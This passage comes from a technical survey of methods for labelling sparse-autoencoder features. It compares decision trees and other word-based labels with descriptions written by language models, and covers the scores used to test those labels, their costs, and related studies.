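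Most of the features are described well by about 100 rules each. This is useful for studying the network, but 100 rules are far too many for a label. The reported precision is also inflated, because the test data were balanced and any rule set that never predicted activity was given a precision of 1.

The scores cover only skip-gram rules, and Friedman and colleagues tested absence rules separately. Among examples that matched a skip-gram rule, 5–25% also contained a suppressing token, and those examples had lower activations on average. When the researchers put one to four copies of the suppressing token in front of texts that activated first-layer features, the average activation fell further with each copy. The share of features with absence rules is less clear. The researchers give it as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different parts of the paper, and their search was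 only a rough check of each feature's strongest pair.

A tree could represent the web-address example as *com (without twitter)*, but only if enough of the sampled texts contained both words. Reading rules from the weights shows the suppression even when such texts are rare, but it works directly only in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a known token. In later layers, the rules refer to other features, which also need labels. A tree avoids this problem because it always relates the feature directly to the words of the text.

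### Rules with categories of words

Exact tokens describe categories such as colours or times of day poorly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced rules, called semantic regexes, that can combine exact strings, any form of a word, and any member of a category. A rule can put these elements in order, allow alternatives, or require a context such as politics. The rule for one feature is any time followed by "p.m."

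A language model writes the rule after processing ten texts that strongly activate the feature. When Boggust and colleagues repeated this with different samples of texts, the method gave exactly the same description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that produce ordinary sentences. Rules were longer and more abstract on average in later layers, which fits the decline in Neuron to Graph's scores.

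These rules can describe a broad category much more briefly than a tree can, but they can't express exceptions. A program can't apply them by matching strings, because something has to decide whether "teal" is a colour or whether a passage is about politics. Boggust and colleagues used a language model for this, so a prediction error may come from the rule or from the model.

### Graphs of co-occurring tokens

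Flat lists also don't show which words occur together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) represents each feature as a graph of the 30 most frequent tokens near its strong activations. A line connects two tokens if they occur together near those activations at least three times. A line between *apple* and *shares* would suggest that the words often appear together when the feature is active, but would not prove that the feature needs both.

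These graphs are meant to group similar features, not label them. The comparison uses how often tokens occur together and ignores which tokens they are, so two features with different vocabularies can end up in the same group. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues grouped 2,048 features from GPT-2 small in this way and checked whether the members of each group mostly had the same type of token, such as letters, digits or symbols. The share of features that matched their group's main type was 0.760 with the graphs, 0.754 with the features' decoder directions and 0.854 with simple token counts.

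Token counts had an advantage in this test because the researchers also used each feature's most frequent tokens to assign its type. But the graphs' result is weak even without that comparison. Grouping by decoder directions produced no mainly alphabetic group, and its score suggests that about three quarters of the features were symbolic, in which case putting every feature in one group would score about 0.75. The graphs did separate some alphabetic features, so they may add information to a word list, but there is little reason to replace the list with them.

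### The methods side by side

In this table, "exceptions" means that a label can show when a word or token is evidence against activity. A built-in predictor predicts activations on new texts without a person or another model interpreting the label. The last column concerns models other than the network under study.

| Method | Input | Word order | Exceptions | Built-in predictor | Needs another language model |
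|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over word occurrences | Active and inactive texts | No | Yes, including within a branch | Yes | No |
| Most activating tokens | Activations on each token | No | No | Only as a token lookup | No |
| Average TF-IDF | Active texts and word counts for the collection | Only within short phrases | No | No | No |
| Log-odds ratios | Active and inactive texts | No | Only words that are negative overall | No | No |
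| KeyBERT keywords | Strongly active texts | Only within short phrases | No | No | Yes, for text vectors |
| Sparse linear model | Active and inactive texts | No | One weight per word in all texts | Yes | No |
| Tokens closest to the feature's direction | Weights | No | No | No | No |
| Tokens promoted in the output | Weights | No | No | No, describes effects | No |
| Neuron to Graph | Strongly active texts and altered copies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to suggest replacements |
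| Skip-gram and absence rules | Weights, sometimes with a few texts | Yes | Yes | Yes, tested for skip-grams only | No |
| Semantic regexes | Strongly active texts | Yes | No | No | Yes, to write and apply rules |
| Token co-occurrence graphs | Tokens near strong activations | No | No | No | No |

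## Comparison with descriptions written by language models

The usual way to label a feature is to have a language model describe it in a phrase or sentence. Such a label can name a theme, a tone or one sense of a word, which a list of words can only suggest. However, a person or a model has to apply the label to predict activations, while a program can run the football tree's rule, *goal (without career), league*, on any text.

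### How a language model writes a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline, which they first released in 2024:

1. Run the network on a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens, and record every feature's activations.
2. For each feature, give a language model some passages on which the feature is active and ask for a short description. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.
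3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and test how well it predicts where the feature is active.

Some versions also include inactive passages in step 2, which helps the model rule out descriptions that fit both active and inactive passages. EleutherAI added the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, since these can make the description more precise.

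The label depends on which passages the language model is shown. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the highest activations, the labels were specific but often did not fit passages with weaker activations. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the labels fitted more passages but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions with Llama at $200 per million features. Claude's labels did not score much higher than Llama's, and both were similar to labels that a person wrote.

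### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

There are three common ways to score a written label. Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests predictions for every token. A language model receives the label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation on each token. If *a*ₜ is the actual activation on token *t* and *s*ₜ is the prediction, the score is their Pearson correlation:

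$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

In the headline "Boston win after Reyes scores 31 points", the sports-statistics feature has activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.4, 3.5 and 2.1. A model that predicts 10 for "31" and "points" and 0 for everything else would score 0.88. It misses the weak activation on "scores". Its predictions for "31" and "points" are too high, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

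In detection, the model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, without having to identify the token. For the headline, the correct answer is yes. A tree over word occurrences performs the same task, so detection is the fairest of the three scores for comparing a tree with a written label.

Fuzzing tests whether a label can be used to judge if the correct tokens in a passage are marked. Marks on "scores 31 points" would be correct, but marks on "Boston win after" would not. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out the required context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

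Simulation costs far more than the other two. The table shows what Paulo and colleagues estimated for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the same prices, writing the 100,000 labels with Llama costs $20, and even testing them by detection costs 29 times as much. Decision trees save the most money on testing, because testing a tree doesn't require a language model.

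The cheaper scores, fuzzing and detection, don't appear to be worse than simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well the labels of 81 features fitted particular passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Comparing vectors for the label and the passage is even cheaper, at about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation was only 0.32.

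### Labels that are too broad

A detection score depends heavily on which inactive texts are in the test. For example, the earlier feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Of 1,000 texts, 40 contain "stop" and 12 of those are active, so the label "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 30%. But if we test the label on 100 active texts and 100 random inactive ones, it classifies all the active texts correctly and only about three of the inactive ones incorrectly, for an accuracy of 98.6%. If all the inactive texts in the test contained "stop", its accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

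Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, propose a test of this harder kind. They argue that written labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings, so they look for sentences that resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves. They report that these sentences are better at disproving labels and expose biases in existing methods. They also split each label into components, which should suit a feature with unrelated triggers, such as football and rising prices.

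One method for improving labels includes a "tree-based" explainer that repeatedly refines written explanations. It produces a better explanation, not a decision tree over words.

A label can also score well on one measure and badly on another. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures:

- Clarity: do texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random texts do?
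- Responsiveness: in natural text, are activations higher on passages that express the labelled concept?
- Purity: do the passages with the highest activations all express the concept?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activation make the network write more about the concept?

These measures were also applied to existing labels for 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity. Choosing labels by simulation score alone would therefore favour some neurons that respond to several things.

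One of the mislabelled features is active on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The label's purity is high because nearly all the strongly active passages contain the word "belt". Its clarity is low because a model that writes new texts about belts seldom uses the expression. A tree could easily make the same mistake, especially if few texts in the sample mention belts that people wear.

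Most of the feature names written by a language model in *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) failed a strict test. The model named 11,082 features that are active on clinical-trial documents. A second model, given only a feature's name, then had to pick out the passages in a new set where that feature was active. Shen kept a name if the second model's yes-or-no predictions had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7 with the true answers. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the second model would reach 0.7 by sorting 85% of each kind correctly. Only 1,772 names (16%) passed.

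The strict pass mark also helped to separate trained features from random ones. The share of features that could get a passing label was about half as large when Shen used a random dictionary or the model's own neurons. Korznikov and colleagues compared average interpretability scores and found almost no gap between partly random and trained autoencoders. The studies differ in many ways, but average scores may not show a difference in how many features have a very accurate label.

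### Word lists and written labels for the same features

The closest published comparison of the two kinds of label comes from the study of medical search by Bouchacourt and Brison. They trained an autoencoder on embeddings of passages and queries from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts. It has 3,072 features, of which 64 are active on each text. Every feature got three labels:

- a word list with the highest average TF-IDF in the ten texts that most strongly activate the feature
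- a written label, with a topic, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords
- the example texts themselves, with two inactive passages for contrast

MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion weights, wrote the labels and then used each kind to estimate the probability that the feature was active on new texts. The test used up to three active and three inactive texts per feature, none from an article that had supplied examples. Bouchacourt and Brison counted a text as active only if the feature was among the text's 20 strongest. The score is the correlation between the estimated probability and whether the feature was active. They made all the labels from CURE and used them unchanged on five other collections.

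| Collection | Word list | Written label | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used for training) | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.308 |
| MIRIAD | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.216 |
| Medical Sciences | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.183 |
| NFCorpus | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.190 |
| Biology | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.142 |

The written labels do slightly better on five of the six collections, but the gap is never more than 0.021. Both kinds of label lose much of their accuracy outside CURE. A correlation of 0.44 is modest. Given one active and one inactive text from CURE, the model would assign the higher probability to the active one about 74% of the time.

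The example texts do worst, partly because they lead the model to overestimate activity. On inactive texts, its average estimate was 0.27 with the examples, 0.11 with the word list and 0.06 with the written label. A long set of examples contains many details that can match a new text by chance, and the two shorter labels omit most of them.

With features from two other embedding models, the written labels did better in ten of twelve comparisons and tied in one. But in all of these tests, MedGemma used labels it had written itself. Bouchacourt and Brison repeated the first experiment with two other models making the predictions, and the written labels lost their advantage. The table gives averages over the six collections.

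| Model that makes the predictions | Word list | Written label | Example texts | Collections where the word list beats the written label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 6 of 6 |

The score of a written label changes by up to 0.12 when a different model makes the predictions, which is far more than the difference in score between a written label and a word list. Written labels do have one advantage, which is greater agreement between models. The correlation between two models' predictions was 0.49–0.83 with written labels, 0.42–0.71 with word lists and 0.17–0.56 with example texts.

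People did much better than the models. Five medical experts used written labels to judge 30 passages, one for each of 30 features. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and sorted 27 of the 30 correctly. But Bouchacourt and Brison drew these features from the 60 with the best scores, and the experts did not try the word lists. This shows that experts can use a good written label, but it doesn't show that they would do worse with a good word list.

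The study is only indirect evidence about trees, because Bouchacourt and Brison had a language model interpret the word lists and did not test a program that predicts activity from the words directly. The comparison may also be unfair to written labels, since a larger model could probably write better ones. The written labels include keywords, so the comparison does not fully separate the two kinds of label. Half of the test texts were active, while the average feature is active on only 2% of texts, so any of these labels would produce many more false alarms in ordinary use.

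### Training a model to write labels

Newer methods use activations to correct labels as well as score them. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues have a language model propose several explanations for a feature, design experiments to test them, and revise them based on the activations. This resembles what a careful researcher would do by hand, but it requires repeated work on every feature.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, put most of the work into training instead. Their model receives a feature's direction **d**ᵢ, inserted among its own internal vectors, and writes a label without any example texts. Training has three stages:

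1. The model learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.
2. For each of several thousand new features, it writes six candidate labels. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces. The model then trains on pairs of labels, learning to prefer the one with the higher score.
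3. The improved model writes new candidates, and the second stage repeats.

He et al. use three main measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences from the label, and the score is the share that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. The input score is the share of labels for which five sentences that fit the label activate the feature more on average than five unrelated ones. For the output score, a judge sees three sets of texts and has to pick the set that the network wrote while the feature was strengthened, so guessing would give 33%.

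The comparison covered two layers in each of three networks, with 300 new features per layer. SAEExplainer had the best generative accuracy in all six layers and the best input and output scores in five layers each. In another test, people read a feature's label and two texts on related subjects, then chose which one activated the feature. The table shows the results of this test and the generative accuracy for two of the layers.

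| Source of the label | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 33.9% | 16.2% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 18.6% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 18.8% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 26.6% | 43.7 |

The default labels barely helped people tell an active text from a similar inactive one. People made 31 correct choices out of 50, and guessing would give 25. Most of the improvement on the Llama layer comes from using a stronger model. The special training adds only a few points, and the exact gain is uncertain because the significance test uses a score of 52.5% for GPT-5, while the main results give 54.5%. The higher score would reduce SAEExplainer's advantage from about six points to four.

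He and colleagues also checked whether different features had nearly the same label. They counted how many of the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. If labels were unrelated to directions, we would expect 10%. The result was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. The default labels include many phrases like "technical terms related to web development", which fit many unrelated features.

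SAEExplainer's main weakness is that its training score rewards only the strongest activation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the football feature has activation 20 on texts about penalties and 2 on all other football news. The label "penalties" would score much higher than "football news", although "penalties" covers only 5% of the active texts. The three measures wouldn't fully reveal this, because none of them measures how many naturally occurring active texts a label covers. A related trade-off appeared when He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. Generative accuracy rose but the output score fell, and they suggest that selecting for high activations narrows the labels.

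Some of the improved labels are close to word lists. GPT-5 labelled one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer labelled it as film titles that include the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles produced an activation four times the recorded maximum. A tree would probably label this feature *hates*, which omits the film titles but is more accurate than GPT-5's label.

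Training takes about ten hours per layer on a single graphics processor for the two smaller networks, and twice as long for the largest. After that, labelling a feature requires no texts. SAEExplainer works only when the labelling model's internal vectors are the same size as those of the network being studied. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also generate labels from feature directions. They report that a small adapter extends their method to features from other language models.

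### Where each kind of label works better

A written label can be too broad. In one search from the medical study, a feature with the written label "laboratory" was inactive on a passage that recommends testing blood lipids and liver function every three months but doesn't contain the word "laboratory". A reader of the written label would expect the feature to be active there, while the one-word list *laboratory* would correctly predict that it is inactive.

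A feature labelled "kidney stones" was strongly active on a passage about "urolithiasis" and "stone episodes" that never mentions kidneys. A tree could include "urolithiasis" only if the word occurred in enough of the sampled texts to survive pruning. A language model can recognise the term from its training, so the written label is clearly better here. Written labels are also clearly better for features that respond to tone, to one sense of an ambiguous word, or to a category with hundreds of members.

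Language models' general knowledge also makes written labels harder to check. A written label can sound convincing even when it is wrong, and its score depends on both the label and the model that applies it. A tree makes the same predictions no matter who runs it, so anyone can count its errors exactly.

Decision trees produce more repeatable labels than language models do. The same texts and settings produce the same tree, apart from ties, while a language model may describe the same feature differently after a change of prompt or an update. But both kinds of label can change when the sample of texts changes.

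The methods also differ in how they limit length. Each extra word in a tree has to improve the fit by more than α, but a language model can add qualifications without meeting such a threshold. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores ignore the length of a label, although they think shorter labels are generally more useful. One of SAEExplainer's labels lists a programming language, two files, a class and two further concepts for a single feature. This detail may help a model write activating texts, but it makes the label hard to understand quickly.

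Neither a tree nor an ordinary written label works well when a feature's effects on the network's output are easier to describe than the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its label had a detection score of 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. For such features, a language model can instead describe the texts that the network writes while the feature is strengthened. These labels tended to score slightly better on features with low fuzzing scores, so they partly cover the features that ordinary labels describe poorly.

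For a large autoencoder, it makes sense to start with trees because they take little compute to fit and test. Features with a high F1 on new texts, a short word list and words that pass the insertion tests may not need a label written by a language model. Written labels are worth the extra compute for the remaining features, and for any feature whose word list suggests a theme that the words don't fully cover.

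### Combining trees and language models

The language model that writes the label could use the tree's words as evidence. For the football feature, the model would receive some active and inactive texts and the tree's counts. The feature is active on 54 of the 55 texts with "goal" but not "career", none of the five with both words, and 32 of the 40 with "league" but not "goal". The model might then write "news about football, but not goals in the sense of ambitions".

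Nobody appears to have published a test of this proposal, but Shen's study of clinical trials gives some reason to include the counts. Shen gave a language model evidence about which features of a trial's plan tend to go with outcomes such as early termination. Giving the model only the feature names lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points on average, while giving it the names with the direction and strength of each association raised it by 10.6 points. When Shen reversed the directions, accuracy on most tasks fell well below the model's unaided accuracy. A bad tree could mislead the label writer in the same way, so it would be sensible to produce one label with the tree's evidence and one without, and keep whichever predicts new texts better.

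A tree could also serve as a baseline for a written label. Both would predict activity on the same unseen texts, with active and inactive texts in their natural proportions. If the football tree has an F1 of 0.88 and the written label has 0.80, the written label is longer but a worse guide to when the feature is active. The written label should be tried with two different models, since the medical study shows how much the choice of model matters. This comparison is also untested for trees, but the near-tie between TF-IDF lists and written labels suggests that the baseline would often be hard to beat.

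The texts that the tree misclassifies would be a particularly informative test of a written label. The football tree has 23 errors: one inactive text with "goal", eight inactive texts with "league", and 14 active texts with neither word. A label that only restates the tree's words would fail on nearly all of them. A label that captures the theme should apply to football reports that use other words, but not to articles about the League of Nations. The inactive texts would also be close negatives of the kind that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi recommend, and finding them takes no extra work. This test is also a proposal, and the label would still need a score on ordinary texts because these 23 are all unusual.

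In ACT, a published system by Grari and colleagues, a language model writes the questions in a decision tree. The same design could predict a feature's activity, with questions such as "Does this text report on a match?" However, a language model would have to answer every question for every text, whereas a word tree needs little computation.

The other example is Ma and colleagues' study of supposed reasoning features. They inserted tokens first, and used a language model to look for counterexamples only when the insertions had not explained a feature. Labelling could follow the same order, with a tree for every feature and a language model for those that the tree describes badly.
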